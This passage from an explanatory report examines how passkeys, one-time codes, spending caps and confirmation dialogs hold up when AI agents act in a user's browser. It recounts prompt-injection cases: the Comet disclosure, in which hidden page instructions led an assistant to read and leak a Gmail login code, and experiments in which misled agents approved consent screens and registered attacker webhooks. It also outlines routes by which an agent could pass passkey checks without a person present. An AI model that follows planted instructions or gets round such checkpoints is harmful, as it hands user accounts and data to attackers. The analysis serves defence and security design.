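Mastercard has a similar record called Verifiable Intent. In April 2026, the FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry group behind passkeys, announced that it would develop standards for agent payments from AP2 and Verifiable Intent. Its *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* describes both as starting points for its working group to evaluate and develop, so the final standards may differ.

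In September 2026, Mastercard introduced an option that gives an AI agent a virtual card and lets it shop without asking before each purchase (Sataua, *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout*, 2026). Cardholders can cap the spending, restrict the agent to certain retailers or require approval at checkout. Visa was still deploying its equivalent, Visa Intelligent Commerce. According to PYMNTS's *Visa and Mastercard Put Tokens in Charge of AI Commerce* (2026), both networks rely on tokens, which stand in for the real card number.

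Mastercard told Sataua that agent purchases would have the same protections as other card purchases. When asked who would be responsible for an incorrect or unauthorized purchase, the company pointed to Verifiable Intent but didn't say who would pay if an agent went outside its instructions. A signed record would help show that the agent bought the wrong item, but it wouldn't determine who has to pay for it.

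In a survey commissioned by the payments company ACI Worldwide, only 7% of US and UK fashion shoppers would let an AI assistant make purchases under preset conditions without asking for approval. Mastercard's digital chief, Pablo Fourez, expects shoppers to gain confidence by using AI agents, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Bets Shoppers Will Trust AI Agents One Purchase at a Time* (2026).

The tidying agent can buy things without any of these schemes, because it has an open session at a shop with a saved card, and the shop won't require a mandate when someone presses "Buy now". A user who wants a firm limit could delete the saved card and give the agent a virtual one capped at $50. The cap would block a $400 purchase, but the agent could still buy the wrong $40 item.

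## Passkeys and proof that a person is present

A passkey checkpoint requires a touch, a fingerprint or a PIN before the site performs an action, whereas a spending cap limits an agent's purchases even if nobody is watching. How well the checkpoint stops an agent depends on which device or software holds the passkey, and a site usually can't be sure which one does.

### What the site receives

Passkeys use WebAuthn, whose current version became an official web standard on 25 August 2026. W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026) uses the word "authenticator" for whatever holds the passkey's private key, which might be a USB security key, a chip in a laptop or an ordinary program. At a checkpoint, the authenticator signs a response, and the site checks the signature with the public key it stored when the user registered the passkey. Four parts of the response matter here:

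- The challenge is the random value that the site sent with its request.
- The origin is the address of the site whose page asked for the signature. The browser supplies it, so a signature given to a fake bank page won't work at the real bank.
- The user-presence flag indicates that someone interacted with the authenticator, typically by touching it.
- The user-verification flag indicates that the authenticator checked a fingerprint, a face, a PIN or a password.

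The user presence and user verification flags share one byte with several others. User presence adds 1 to the byte's value, user verification adds 4, and two backup flags add 8 and 16. One of W3C's test examples has the value 25 (1 + 8 + 16), which means the user was present and the passkey has a backup, but the authenticator didn't verify the user. With verification, the value would be 29. A site that requires verification has to refuse 25 and accept 29.

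An agent can't change the flags byte from 25 to 29 on the way to the site, because the signature covers it, but a program that holds the private key can write 29 before signing. The file *passkey_types/ctap2/flags.rs* on docs.rs, from an open-source passkey library, defines the flags as named bits that a program can switch on.

### Who draws each prompt

Suppose the mail provider in the tidying example requires user verification before it turns on forwarding. The agent is working on the user's laptop, which has a fingerprint reader. The agent fills in a forwarding address and clicks "Save".

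1. The page displays "Confirm it's you" above a button, and the agent clicks the button.
2. The page's code asks the browser for a signature. The request includes a new challenge and the setting `userVerification: "required"`.
3. The browser or the operating system displays the site's name and the available passkeys.
4. The operating system asks for a fingerprint and usually offers the PIN as an alternative.
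5. The authenticator sets both flags and signs, and the page sends the response to the mail provider.
6. The mail provider checks the challenge, origin, signature and flags, then turns on forwarding.

What the agent can do at each prompt depends on whether it controls only the page or the whole desktop.

| Prompt | Usually drawn by | Agent confined to the page | Agent that controls the desktop |
|---|---|---|---|
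| "Confirm it's you" | page | can click | can click |
| Choice of passkey | browser or operating system | can't reach it | can probably click |
| Fingerprint | operating system | can't supply it | can't supply it |
| PIN | operating system | can't reach it | might type a PIN it knows, unless the system blocks simulated typing |

Some agents come built into the browser, in which case the browser's maker decides whether they can operate its own windows.

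The mail provider must both request verification and check the flag. An agent that can run code in the page, where the request starts, might change "required" to "discouraged", much as it could remove `max_age` from a login request. The default setting, "preferred", also allows a response without verification. Temoshok and colleagues tell US agencies to set verification to "preferred" and then inspect the flag. If the flag isn't set, agencies must count the passkey as a single factor.

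As with payments, the passkey prompt doesn't describe the action. One of W3C's sample prompts reads "Sign in with your passkey to examplepay.com?", and a user might see similar wording when approving a settings change. The user may also not look at the page if the agent has been doing all the work there.

### Five authenticators and two flags

The same flags can mean quite different things, depending on the authenticator.

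| Authenticator | What the flags guarantee | On whose word | Can the site tell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security key that needs only a touch | someone touched the key | the key's maker | only if the key proves its model |
| Laptop fingerprint reader | an enrolled finger matched, or the PIN was correct | the laptop's or operating system's maker | not from the flags, which don't distinguish a finger from a PIN |
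| Device PIN | someone or something entered the PIN | the same maker | not from the flags, which are the same as for a fingerprint |
| Synced passkey in a password manager | the manager made whatever check its developer chose | the manager's developer | it can see that the passkey syncs, but not how the manager checked |
| Software that sets the flags itself | nothing | whoever runs the software | only by refusing authenticators that can't prove their model |

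The security key gives the best evidence of presence, since software can't normally press its button. But anyone in the room can press it. If the site requires verification, the key also needs a PIN or a fingerprint. Most keys have no screen, so the user types the PIN into a window on the computer. A desktop agent that knew the PIN could type it there, but it would still need someone to touch the key.

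A fingerprint reader is weaker proof that a person is present than it seems, because the authenticator may accept a PIN instead. W3C recommends offering more than one method so that people whose fingerprints don't scan can still get in. If the user has told the agent the PIN, the agent might pass the checkpoint with nobody in the room, and the mail provider would receive the same 4 in the flags byte as after a fingerprint scan. Temoshok and colleagues mention an optional extension that reports which method the authenticator used. They also warn that a PIN typed into a computer is safe only if the computer has no malware, such as a program that records keystrokes. A desktop agent has much the same access as malware.

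With a synced passkey, the password manager decides what counts as user verification. If it accepted an unlocked vault, it could set the user-verification flag hours after the user last touched the computer. This is more of a concern with managers that act for agents. In *The 2FA Illusion*, Wang, Arora and Reiter studied 50 major websites in 2024 and counted a passkey as one factor because a site can't verify how the user unlocked it. The websites differed on whether a passkey could replace two factors.

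Software that sets its own flags already exists for testing websites. W3C defines virtual authenticators for automated browsers, with a command that sets whether the simulated user passes verification. An agent that controls the browser through a testing tool might be able to create one. The virtual authenticator wouldn't have the private key for the user's existing passkey, so the agent would first have to register a new passkey on the account. Daffalla and colleagues found that some services allow this without further proof. On those services, the agent could then pass passkey checkpoints with nobody present.

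Under a W3C rule, if a passkey has never been used with verification, the site must not rely on the flag the first time it appears and should ask for another factor. The rule doesn't apply if the flag was already set at registration, so the agent could avoid it by setting the flag from the start. The better defence is the closure rule, which says that adding a passkey should require proof at least as strong as the checkpoints the new passkey can pass.

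### Attestation

A site can exclude such software by requiring attestation, which is signed evidence of what kind of authenticator created a passkey. In the basic version, the manufacturer installs an extra key in each device. When the user registers a passkey, the device signs the new public key with this key. The site traces the signature to the manufacturer through a certificate and can look up the model in a public database. Devices of the same model often share the extra key, so the signature identifies the model but not the owner.

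An authenticator can also send no attestation, or sign it with the new passkey's own key. In either case, the site can still read a model number and the other flags, but it can't verify them. Yubico, which makes security keys, describes the flag for passkeys that can be backed up as "only a hint and not a guarantee" unless trusted attestation supports it.

Most consumer sites have good reason not to require attestation. According to Temoshok and colleagues, few consumer products supply it, and a site that required it would probably push people towards weaker methods such as text-message codes. They recommend attestation for US government workplaces but advise public-facing sites to accept synced passkeys without it. This advice makes sense for protecting against fake login pages, because even a passkey of unknown make won't sign in to the real site from a fake one. Without attestation, however,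 the site can't distinguish a fingerprint reader from a program that always sets both flags.

Attestation wouldn't stop every agent. If an agent types the correct PIN into a real laptop, the site can confirm the laptop's model but still wrongly conclude that a person was there.

### What NIST means by intent

NIST uses the term "authentication intent" for a process that makes the user respond explicitly to every request. This is meant to stop malware from using an authenticator without its owner's knowledge. The authenticator itself has to establish intent, for instance by waiting for a button press. A face scan may not establish intent, because a phone's camera can capture the user's face while they are doing something else. When it doesn't, NIST requires an explicit action such as tapping a button.

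If the user leaves a security key plugged in, an agent still can't use it repeatedly after a single touch, because each signature needs a new touch. But a touch shows only authentication intent, which is the same whether the user presses the button to log in or to forward all their mail.

NIST accepts synced passkeys at Level 2 and counts the fingerprint or PIN as evidence of intent. The cloud service must encrypt the keys and protect them with two-factor login or its equivalent, and the signing must take place on the user's own device. NIST doesn't accept synced passkeys at Level 3, because they can leave the device.

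Sharing is harder to control. Some providers let people share passkeys as a safer alternative to sharing passwords, and Temoshok and colleagues advise agencies to assume that the public may share any synced passkey. They note that people can also share other authenticators, even phone approvals, by letting someone else respond for them. A user who gives an agent access to a password manager does something similar.

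### Matching a number on a phone

Instead of using a passkey, many sites ask the user to approve a request on their phone. In the simplest version, the phone displays "Approve" and "Deny". Someone who has stolen the password can send one request after another until the owner presses "Approve" by mistake or to stop the interruptions.

Number matching makes users less likely to approve a thief's login by mistake. The login page displays a number, and the user must enter it on the phone or choose it from a short list. The user can't see the thief's screen, so a guess at a two-digit number has a 1 in 100 chance of being right. A fake login page can still get around this by showing the victim the number from the real page. NIST doesn't consider copying a code by hand resistant to phishing, because nothing ties the code to a particular session.

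Entering the number from the login page into an authenticator app normally shows that the person with the phone is also looking at the computer. An agent in the browser weakens this evidence because it can read the number and send the user a message such as "Please enter 47 in your authenticator app." The user might be on a train and never see the page. The phone's owner has still taken part, which is better than nothing, but they know only what the agent told them about the request.

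### Taking away the passcode

Stolen Device Protection, an iPhone setting, deals with the weakness of the PIN more directly. Apple designed it to protect a stolen phone from a thief who knows the passcode. Apple's *About Stolen Device Protection for iPhone* explains that, away from familiar places such as home and work, the owner has to use Face ID or Touch ID for certain actions and cannot enter the passcode instead. These actions include using saved passwords and passkeys, filling in a saved payment card in Safari, and erasing the phone.

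More serious changes also have a delay. To change the Apple Account password or the phone's passcode, or to add a fingerprint, the user has to pass a face or fingerprint check, wait an hour, and pass another. The owner can use the hour to mark the phone as lost. Apple also blocks changes to these settings on its account website, which would otherwise be one of the other ways to make them.

These rules would make a passkey response from the phone much better evidence that the owner was there, because an agent or a thief couldn't substitute the passcode. The owner would also have an hour before the second scan to reconsider a change that an agent had proposed. But unless the user applies the rules everywhere, the passcode works at home, where many people are likely to leave an agent running. Even away from home, it still works for Apple Pay purchases. A site can't tell from the WebAuthn flags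 whether the setting is on.

Apple's approach causes problems for people whose face or fingerprint doesn't scan reliably, which W3C's advice about alternatives addresses. Limiting the strict rules to unfamiliar places seems a reasonable compromise for theft, though it does little to protect against an agent at home.

### Touching the sensor to get an agent moving again

People may conclude from a verified passkey response that a person was there, that this person was the account holder, and that the account holder understood the action. The evidence for each conclusion is different.

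Suppose the user starts the tidying agent and goes to lunch. While the user is out, text in an email misleads the agent into setting up forwarding to a stranger's address. The user comes back to find the agent waiting with the message, "I need you to confirm it's you so I can finish sorting your mail." The operating system's prompt names the mail provider and asks for a fingerprint. The user touches the sensor, and the mail provider receives the right challenge, the right origin and both flags.

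The account holder was present, but thought they were restarting a stalled sorting job and didn't know that the touch would turn on forwarding. The agent may not have been hiding anything, if it had interpreted the forwarding rule as part of the job. Neither attestation nor a better fingerprint reader would have helped, because the fingerprint was genuine.

W3C's definition of user consent includes "reading and understanding prompts", but an authenticator can detect only a gesture. White (2026) similarly argues in *Authentication does not equal authorization* that passkeys can confirm who logged in but not what that person meant to do. GitHub's name "Proof of Presence" is accurate in this respect because it refers only to presence, not understanding.

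The evidence about identity isn't certain either. W3C notes that several people may enroll fingerprints on one device or know the same PIN, and the site will treat them all as one user. If the user's partner had touched the laptop's sensor instead, the response could have looked the same.

If the mail provider's server links each challenge to one pending change, a touch that the user misunderstands can approve only that change, whereas in sudo mode it would unlock others too. The user would still need a separate display, as in transaction signing, to notice the stranger's address.

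### Work on passkeys for agents

The August 2026 version of WebAuthn has no flag that indicates whether a person or an AI agent started the request.

The FIDO Alliance, which is also working on agent payments, has set up a working group on authentication for agents. OpenAI has joined the alliance to take part, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI joins FIDO Alliance to help AI agent authentication push*. The alliance says there is currently "no consistent way to verify user intent". It wants users to be able to let an agent sign in for them without giving it their credentials, see what the agent did, and withdraw its access. The group also plans to set clear boundaries between actions users start and actions agents start.

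These are still aims. In September, the alliance's chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that there was still no settled way to confirm who or what had initiated an agent's transaction. Without waiting for a standard, the security company Token has introduced fingerprint authentication for AI agents, according to *Biometrics bridge human authorization and AI agent activity* (Burt, 2026).

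## One-time codes an agent can read

In the lunch example, the agent had to wait for the user to come back and touch the fingerprint sensor. Many sites instead use a one-time code, a short code that works only once or for a short time. The site sends it by email or text message, or an app generates it. If the agent can read the code, it can pass the checkpoint while the user is still at lunch.

### What the sender assumes

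Suppose the shop in the tidying example requires an emailed code before it changes the account's email address. The shop generates a random six-digit number, stores it with the pending change, and emails it to the current address. If the browser returns the same number within ten minutes, the shop makes the change. A single guess has a one-in-a-million chance of being right, so the shop can be fairly sure the number came from the mailbox.

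NIST uses the term "out-of-band secret" for a short-lived secret that a site sends to a user's device through a separate channel to verify that the user has the device. An emailed code is weaker evidence of this because people can open a mailbox on any device. The code shows only that whoever controls the session got it from someone who can read the mailbox. The shop accepts it as evidence that the user is the account holder because it assumes that an intruder in the session can't also read the mailbox.

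A one-time code sent by email can stop a thief abroad who has copied the shop's cookie, because the thief probably can't read the user's mailbox. An agent with that mailbox open in the next tab can copy the code into the form within seconds, and the shop receives exactly what it would have received from the user.

### Independence depends on who can reach the factors

Two factors are independent against a particular intruder if getting one doesn't also give that intruder the other. A password and a texted code are independent against a thief who found the password in a data breach, but not against someone holding the user's unlocked phone with the password saved on it.

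In the break-even rule, *s* is the share of illegitimate actions that a checkpoint stops. For a code, *s* is roughly one minus the chance that whoever controls the session can also read the code. If one cookie thief in 20 can read the victim's email, an emailed code stops 95% of thieves. If an agent controls the session and has the mailbox open, that chance is close to 1, so the code stops almost nothing. A second emailed code wouldn't help, because the agent could read that too.

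The payments company Circle has a system much like this for its wallets, which let AI agents spend USDC, a digital currency worth about a dollar. The user logs in with an emailed code, and by default the wallet can transfer up to 100 USDC a month. According to Circle's *Custom policies*, setting a different spending policy triggers a second emailed code. Circle's *How-to: Authenticate an agent wallet* therefore warns users never to give an agent unrestricted access to their email. An agent with that access could request a higher limit, read the second code and confirm the change itself.

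European payment law also requires factors to be independent, in addition to requiring more than one. Article 9 of *Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), the technical standards that contain the dynamic linking rule, requires banks to ensure that a breach of one factor doesn't make the others unreliable. If a factor is used on a multi-purpose device such as a phone, the bank must also keep the software in a separate secure environment and check for tampering. Under the text of the successor law published by the Council of the EU, a bank could combine two biometric factors, even though both belong to the same category, if this didn't lower security. The European Banking Authority would write guidelines on judging their independence.

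It isn't clear how these rules apply to an agent. They concern breaches and altered devices, and there may be neither when an agent reads a code in its user's mailbox with the user's permission.

### Four places a code can appear

| Where the code appears | Can a browser agent read it? | What the agent needs |
|---|---|---|
| Email | usually | a browser that is signed in to the mailbox, or a direct connection to the mail service |
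| Text message mirrored to a computer | often | a signed-in messaging web page, or control of the desktop if the texts appear in a separate program |
| App-generated code in a browser-based password manager | sometimes | an unlocked manager that fills in the code or that the agent can operate |
| Separate phone only | no | a user who passes the code on |

Email is the easiest channel for an agent to read, and the agent often has a good reason to open the mailbox. Closing the mailbox tab doesn't keep the agent out, because the browser keeps the cookie and the agent can open a new tab. Some agents can read email without a tab. Schneier, in *Prompt Injection in AI Browsers*, quotes an account of tests in which an AI browser had access to Gmail messages through its connected services.

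An agent may be able to read codes sent by text message, because many people link their phone to a computer so that they can read and answer texts there. An agent can read texts that appear on a web page, but only one that controls the desktop can read them in a separate program. Texts to an internet phone number can arrive on a web page or in a mailbox without going through a phone. NIST's guidelines used to prohibit sending codes to such numbers but no longer do. A site that texts a code usually can't detect whether the user has linked their phone to a computer.

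An authenticator app generates codes without receiving anything. During setup, the site and the app share a secret, which the app later combines with the current time to compute a code that is typically valid for about 30 seconds. Anyone with a copy of the secret can compute the same codes. Some people keep the secret in a password manager, which can then fill in both the password and the code. This still protects against a thief who has only the password, but an agent that can use the unlocked manager has both factors.

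Recovery codes create a similar problem. Wang, Arora and Reiter found that every site in their study that supported authenticator apps also offered recovery codes. They warn that many users may store these codes alongside their passwords. At 26 of the 33 sites with two-factor login, a password and an authenticator code were enough to log in.

An agent can't read a code that appears only on a separate phone, unless it also operates the phone. It can still ask the user for the code, and the user might provide it. A text message could warn the user by describing the action, for example "482913 is your code to change your email address". An authenticator app can't do this, because it computes the code from only a stored secret and the time. So for a user whose texts aren't mirrored where the agent can read them, a text message that describes the action may protect better against a misled agent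 than an authenticator code does.

### The Comet disclosure

In August 2025, *Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib of the browser company Brave, showed that an attacker could use someone's AI assistant to get a login code from their mailbox. They tested Comet, a browser with a built-in assistant from the AI search company Perplexity. A user asked the assistant to summarize a web page that had instructions hidden in a comment. The assistant followed them: it requested a login code for the user's Perplexity account, read the code in the user's signed-in Gmail, and disclosed the code and the user's email address where the attacker could see them. The attacker could then take over the Perplexity account without the user doing anything beyond asking for the summary.

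Unlike a cookie thief, the attacker started without a session, and also had no password or access to the mailbox. The demonstration used a login code, but the assistant could have read a code for changing an account setting in the same way.

Brave reported the flaw on 25 July 2025. Perplexity introduced a fix two days later, but Brave found the next day that it was incomplete. Tests on 13 August suggested that Perplexity had solved the problem, and Brave published its findings a week later. Later testing showed that Perplexity still hadn't fully mitigated this kind of attack, so Brave reported it again.

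Perplexity already knew this kind of attack was possible, because it had hired the security firm Trail of Bits to audit Comet before launch. The firm's *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes four techniques that made the assistant send a user's Gmail messages to an attacker when the user asked it to summarize a page. Perplexity's security lead said the audit helped the company close these gaps before launch.

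Chaikin and Sahib reported in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (October 2025) that nearly invisible text in a screenshot could also mislead Comet, and that Fellou, another AI browser, had a related weakness. The following day, Perplexity's security team called prompt injection "an unsolved problem across the industry", according to PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection*. Perplexity later responded with a defence called BrowseSafe, which The Decoder covered in *Perplexity's BrowseSafe tries to patch the gaping security holes* (2025).

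Brave was developing a competing assistant, so it had an interest in the comparison, but others were at least as pessimistic. In *Agentic Browser Security*, a blog post about the disclosure, Willison (2025) expected that nobody could build an agentic browser extension safely. He argued that a language model receives the user's instructions and the page's text as a single stream, and that nobody had found a convincing way to separate them.

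These tests are more than a year old, so they don't show how often today's agents would follow such instructions. Hossen's 2026 experiments suggest that planted text can still mislead an undefended agent, which can then read a one-time code from a signed-in mailbox and enter it.

### How much a mailbox can open

Wang, Arora and Reiter measured how far accounts depend on a mailbox or a phone. Between August and October 2024, they recorded what each of their 50 sites required for logging in and for resetting a password, and wrote these requirements as logical rules. Suppose a site requires a password (*P*) and a texted code (*S*) for account access (*X*):

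*X* ⇐ *P* ∧ *S*

The arrow means that having the factors on the right is enough to get what is on the left, and ∧ means "and". If the site also lets users reset the password with a texted code, a further rule applies:

*P* ⇐ *S*

Someone who can read the user's texts can therefore obtain the password too, and the two rules reduce to *X* ⇐ *S*. The site requires two factors, but access to the texts is enough to satisfy both.

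The table shows how many sites someone could get into with different kinds of access, including through password resets.

| What the person has | Sites with one-factor login (of 49) | Sites with two-factor login turned on (of 33) |
|---|---|---|
| Email | 44 | 6 |
| Text messages | 31 | 9 |
| A phone with texts, passkeys and an authenticator app | 34 | 23 |
| The same phone, with email | 48 | 33 |

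Only eight of the 44 sites in the top row let users log in directly with an emailed code. At the other 36, someone with access to the user's email could get in by resetting the password. Two-factor login protected accounts much better against someone with only the mailbox, but at 12 of the 33 sites, an attacker could still get in with just one of email, texts or an authenticator app.

If an agent in the user's browser has access to saved passwords as well as the mailbox, it could log in to 12 of the 33 two-factor sites. If the password manager also held the authenticator secrets, the agent could log in to 30, judging by the rules that Wang and colleagues recorded. The other three accepted only a texted code as the second factor.

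These figures cover only how someone can start a session. Wang and colleagues left out users who were already logged in, stolen cookies and risk-based checks. A site that lets people in by email alone might still require a security key before they change a recovery address, and the study wouldn't have recorded that. But the results do show that signing out of most of these sites before starting an agent achieves little if the mailbox stays open.

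### GitHub's choice of channels

GitHub's sudo mode doesn't accept texted codes, but it accepts emailed ones from users with a social login. GitHub doesn't explain why it treats them differently. Refusing texted codes makes sense as a defense against an attacker who takes over the victim's phone number, as in the South African theft. Accepting emailed codes gives social-login users, who may not have a GitHub password, a way to confirm access.

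GitHub accepts a code sent by email but refuses to send one by text. For anyone who reads texts only on a phone, the reverse would probably protect better against an agent on their laptop, because the agent can open the email but can't see the text. Reading one email could then unlock two hours of gated actions. The emailed code also proves less than a fresh login at the social-login provider would, because it can be read in a mailbox session that began last week.

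### Codes against thieves who have only a cookie

The best argument for emailed codes is that they still stop a remote thief who has stolen one site's cookie. A script injected into the shop's pages might copy the shop's cookie, but it can't read the user's mail. In the earlier example, a checkpoint on email changes saved $0.80 per change and cost $0.10. If agents' mistakes add to the losses from theft, the code still saves the same $0.80, though it doesn't prevent the new losses. A shop therefore shouldn't remove the code just because agents can read it.

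The argument is weaker for other thieves. Malware that copies the shop's cookie from the browser will probably take the mailbox's cookie too. Device-bound sessions help against this malware if the mail provider uses them, but not against someone who sits down at an unattended laptop, where the shop and the mailbox may both be open. A password prompt would often stop that person where an emailed code wouldn't.

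A remote thief might also use the victim's agent to read the mailbox, as the Comet demonstration suggests. The thief would need to get the agent to read a planted message, which is harder than replaying a cookie but doesn't require access to the victim's email.

Chaikin and Sahib recommend that browsers isolate agentic browsing from regular browsing, and point out that an assistant summarizing a discussion doesn't need access to the user's email. If the agent works in a profile that isn't signed in to the mailbox, it can't read the code the shop emails, so the code is an independent check again. This would suit an agent that only shops. The tidying agent needs the mailbox, so the shop would have to require something else, such as a security key or a code that appears only on the user's phone.

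## Confirming intent is different from proving identity

Entering a one-time code that appears only on the user's phone is good evidence that the phone's owner took part, but not that they wanted the shop to change their account's email address. A site confirms intent by asking the user, usually in a dialog box, whether they mean to take the action.

### Four combinations

A site can ask for proof of identity, confirmation of intent, both or neither.

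| | No check of intent | Check of intent |
|---|---|---|
| No new proof of identity | an ordinary click, such as posting a comment or accepting a loan with one tap | "Are you sure?"; typing a repository's name before deleting it; pressing "Allow" to give an application access |
| New proof of identity | a password prompt, or a passkey prompt that doesn't describe the action | transaction signing |

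Smashing Magazine's *How To Manage Dangerous Actions In User Interfaces* (2024) describes the writer's banking app, where tapping a yellow "Get Money" button signed the documents and accepted a loan. The customer had presumably logged in, but the app required neither fresh proof of identity nor confirmation of intent, even though accepting a loan is a serious action.

Deleting a repository on GitHub takes much more effort. According to GitHub's *Deleting a repository*, the user opens the "Danger Zone" on the settings page, clicks to delete the repository, then clicks again to confirm and once more to acknowledge the effects. The user then types the repository's name, to verify that it's the right one, and presses a final button. Someone who sat down at an unattended laptop could do all of this, since the name is on the screen.

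GitHub may ask for proof of identity as well. According to a Linux Handbook tutorial, users may need to enter a password or a two-factor code after the last click. If that's right, deletion is probably one of the gated actions that GitHub's published list leaves out, and the prompt appears only when sudo mode isn't already active.

When an application wants access to someone's account, the service that holds the account shows a consent screen with the application's name and what it wants to do, and the user allows or refuses it. If the service relies on the existing session, clicking "Allow" confirms only the user's intent. GitHub requires reauthentication before a user authorizes an outside application, so it normally checks both identity and intent. During an open sudo window, it checks only intent.

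A site may check both intent and identity without connecting the two checks. When a user types a password after a dialog box, the password isn't tied to what the dialog displayed. Transaction signing connects them because the approval covers the payee and the amount.

### Slips and mistaken beliefs

Confirmation dialogs work best against slips, in which someone means to do one thing but does another, such as pressing "Delete" instead of "Archive". The dialog shows the action they didn't intend, so they have a chance to notice. Dialogs do little about mistaken beliefs, because the person does intend the action. Someone who deletes a folder because they wrongly think they have a backup will read "Delete this folder?" and press yes.

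People can also be wrong about what they are looking at. HTTPie's *How we lost 54k GitHub stars* (2022) describes how the creator of HTTPie, a popular developer tool, accidentally made the project's repository private. GitHub then permanently removed the project's stars, which users give to repositories they like. The creator had just hidden an empty profile page on a personal account and wanted to do the same for the organization, but was in the wrong repository.

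GitHub did display a confirmation box, which warned that the repository would permanently lose all its stars and watchers. The creator already knew that. But the box looked the same for an empty repository as for one with ten years of history, so it did nothing to correct the creator's belief that this one was empty. HTTPie argues that the box should have given the number of people affected. It also recommends milder dialogs for harmless actions, so that people still pay attention to the serious ones. GitHub improved the dialog shortly after the article appeared.

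Hospitals have a similar problem when clinicians enter orders in the wrong patient's record. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* covers about 2.56 million orders for 71,851 patients. Orders for the wrong patient were significantly less common when the record displayed the patient's photograph, which didn't interrupt the clinician. In a children's hospital system, Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues (2024) found that when a photograph was present, the odds of a correction that suggests a wrong-patient order were 40% lower (*Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events*). Neither study was a randomized trial, but both suggest that showing people what they are about to affect can help without adding another dialog.

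### Why people stop reading

Habit makes dialogs even less effective. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues measured this in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), using an app store they built for the study. Each weekday for three weeks, students installed and ranked three Android apps on their own phones. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told the students to reject any app that requested one of four risky permissions, such as charging their credit card or deleting their photos, and the students had passed a quiz on those four.

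At the start, the students rejected 87% of the risky apps. By the end, those who always saw the same warning design rejected 55%, while those whose warning design kept changing rejected 76%. The drop occurred even though the 102 students in the analysis saw fewer than five warnings a day on average.

Some of the decline may have come from boredom, or from seeing that nothing bad happened after a risky installation. But this was equally true of both groups, so it doesn't easily explain the 21-point difference. The students also responded somewhat better after a day or more without warnings, which is another reason for a site to use dialogs sparingly.

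Brain scans show a similar pattern. Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020), in *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*, showed 22 people images of security warnings and ordinary software, repeating each image six times. Activity in visual areas of the brain fell with each repetition. Warnings produced more activity than ordinary screenshots in a few regions, but repetition reduced it there too. This fits what happened in the app store, but it doesn't show that people make worse decisions.

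Habits that people form elsewhere can also make dialogs less effective. *The Fog of Warnings* reports that people who get used to ordinary notifications also pay less attention to security warnings, even if they can consciously tell the two apart. Making warnings look different or require a different response reduced the effect. A mail provider could therefore weaken its forwarding dialog by using the same box for newsletters and product tips.

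Typing a name is one way to make people respond differently, and the evidence for it is fairly good. In *Harder to Ignore?* (2014), Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues had people dismiss the same dialog repeatedly, then changed some of its text. With an ordinary dialog, people who had seen it many times were only a third as likely to respond to the change as people who had seen it a few times. With the two designs that made people interact with the text, repetition made no difference. The experiment tested whether people noticed a change, which is easier than recognizing that a deletion is a bad idea.

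A delay may also help. *The Impact of Multidimensional Warning Messages on Payment Security Behavior* (2026) found in laboratory experiments on mobile payments that fraud warnings slowed people down, most of all when the risk was moderate. People who take longer may be thinking harder, but they don't necessarily respond better.

### The case for undo

Many interface designers would rather remove the confirmation prompt. Platt wrote in *To Confirm is Useless, to Undo Divine* (2005) that he had never seen anyone click "No" in a confirmation box and realize they had avoided an error. *Never Use a Warning When you Mean Undo*, by the designer Aza Raskin (List Apart, 2007), argues that people learn to close a window and click "OK" as one continuous movement, so they have already confirmed by the time they realize they have lost something. A more prominent warning only makes them want to dismiss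 it faster.

Raskin was skeptical of typed names too. The game Guild Wars made players type a character's name before deleting it, and he thought this would make them concentrate on the typing instead of on whether they wanted to lose the character. The later experiments suggest that typed names work better than he thought, at least for getting people to look at the text. But he was right that typing would be unbearable for a common action, such as closing a document.

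Undo lets people recover from mistaken beliefs as well as slips, because they don't have to recognize the error in advance. Raskin's example was Gmail, which offered an undo link after a deletion and kept the message in the trash. GitHub can restore some deleted repositories within 90 days. But HTTPie's creator couldn't stop GitHub from deleting the project's stars, which took half an hour. GitHub then declined to restore them, although it had restored one of its own projects after the same accident.

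How long the undo lasts matters more with an agent. A person who deletes the wrong message usually notices within seconds, so an undo link that disappears after ten seconds is often enough. If the tidying agent deletes the message while its user is at lunch, the link will be gone before the user returns, but the user can still recover the message from the trash unless the agent has emptied it. A recovery period that nobody in the session can shorten would be safer.

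Granting access is also hard to undo fully. A user can withdraw an application's permission to read a mailbox, but this doesn't remove copies the application has already made. A consent screen therefore has to prevent mistaken approvals, so it matters who presses the button.

### An agent on the consent screen

An AI agent typically processes a dialog's text each time, so habituation isn't the obvious problem. It can also copy a repository's name from the page, so having to type the name is no obstacle. A specific dialog may well lead the agent to cancel if it has clicked the wrong row in a list, but if it has misunderstood what its user wants, it will probably confirm, much as a mistaken person would. Either way, the site receives the same click it would have received from the account holder.

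Hossen tested this in June 2026 using planted notes in two scenarios. The agents ran on either Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and controlled the browser through browser-use, an open-source framework. They received each page as text, without screenshots.

In the consent scenario, the user asked the agent only to summarise a page about exporting billing data. A note on that page directed the agent to a consent screen on another site, where an application called Billing Export Helper requested access to the user's workspace. The screen named the application and the workspace, displayed an access code containing the word "privileged", and had a single button, "Approve access". The agents pressed it in all 53 attack runs that had no defence.

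In the webhook scenario, the user asked the agent to complete any pending setup tasks in a guide. The note supplied an outside web address, and in all 20 attack runs the agents registered that address to receive the account's billing events. Their action is a little more understandable here, because the user had asked for setup work without saying where the events should go. The tidying agent's instructions are similarly vague.

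Together these make up the 73 attack runs. The agents took neither action in the 92 runs with a harmless note, but in the consent scenario the harmless page also lacked the link to the consent screen, so those agents had no obvious way to reach it. The 20 harmless webhook runs are a better comparison because they kept the link to the settings page.

Rewording the consent screen didn't help. In ten of the 53 runs, it included a request to review the application, the workspace and the access code before approving, and Haiku approved every time.

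The details on the screen helped more when the task gave the agent something to compare them with. In another test, the user authorized access to one workspace but the screen requested access to a different one. GPT-5.5 noticed the mismatch and withheld approval in all eight runs, while Haiku tried to approve in all five. A dialog can therefore help some agents catch errors, much as it helps people catch slips, but only if the agent clearly understands what the user wanted.

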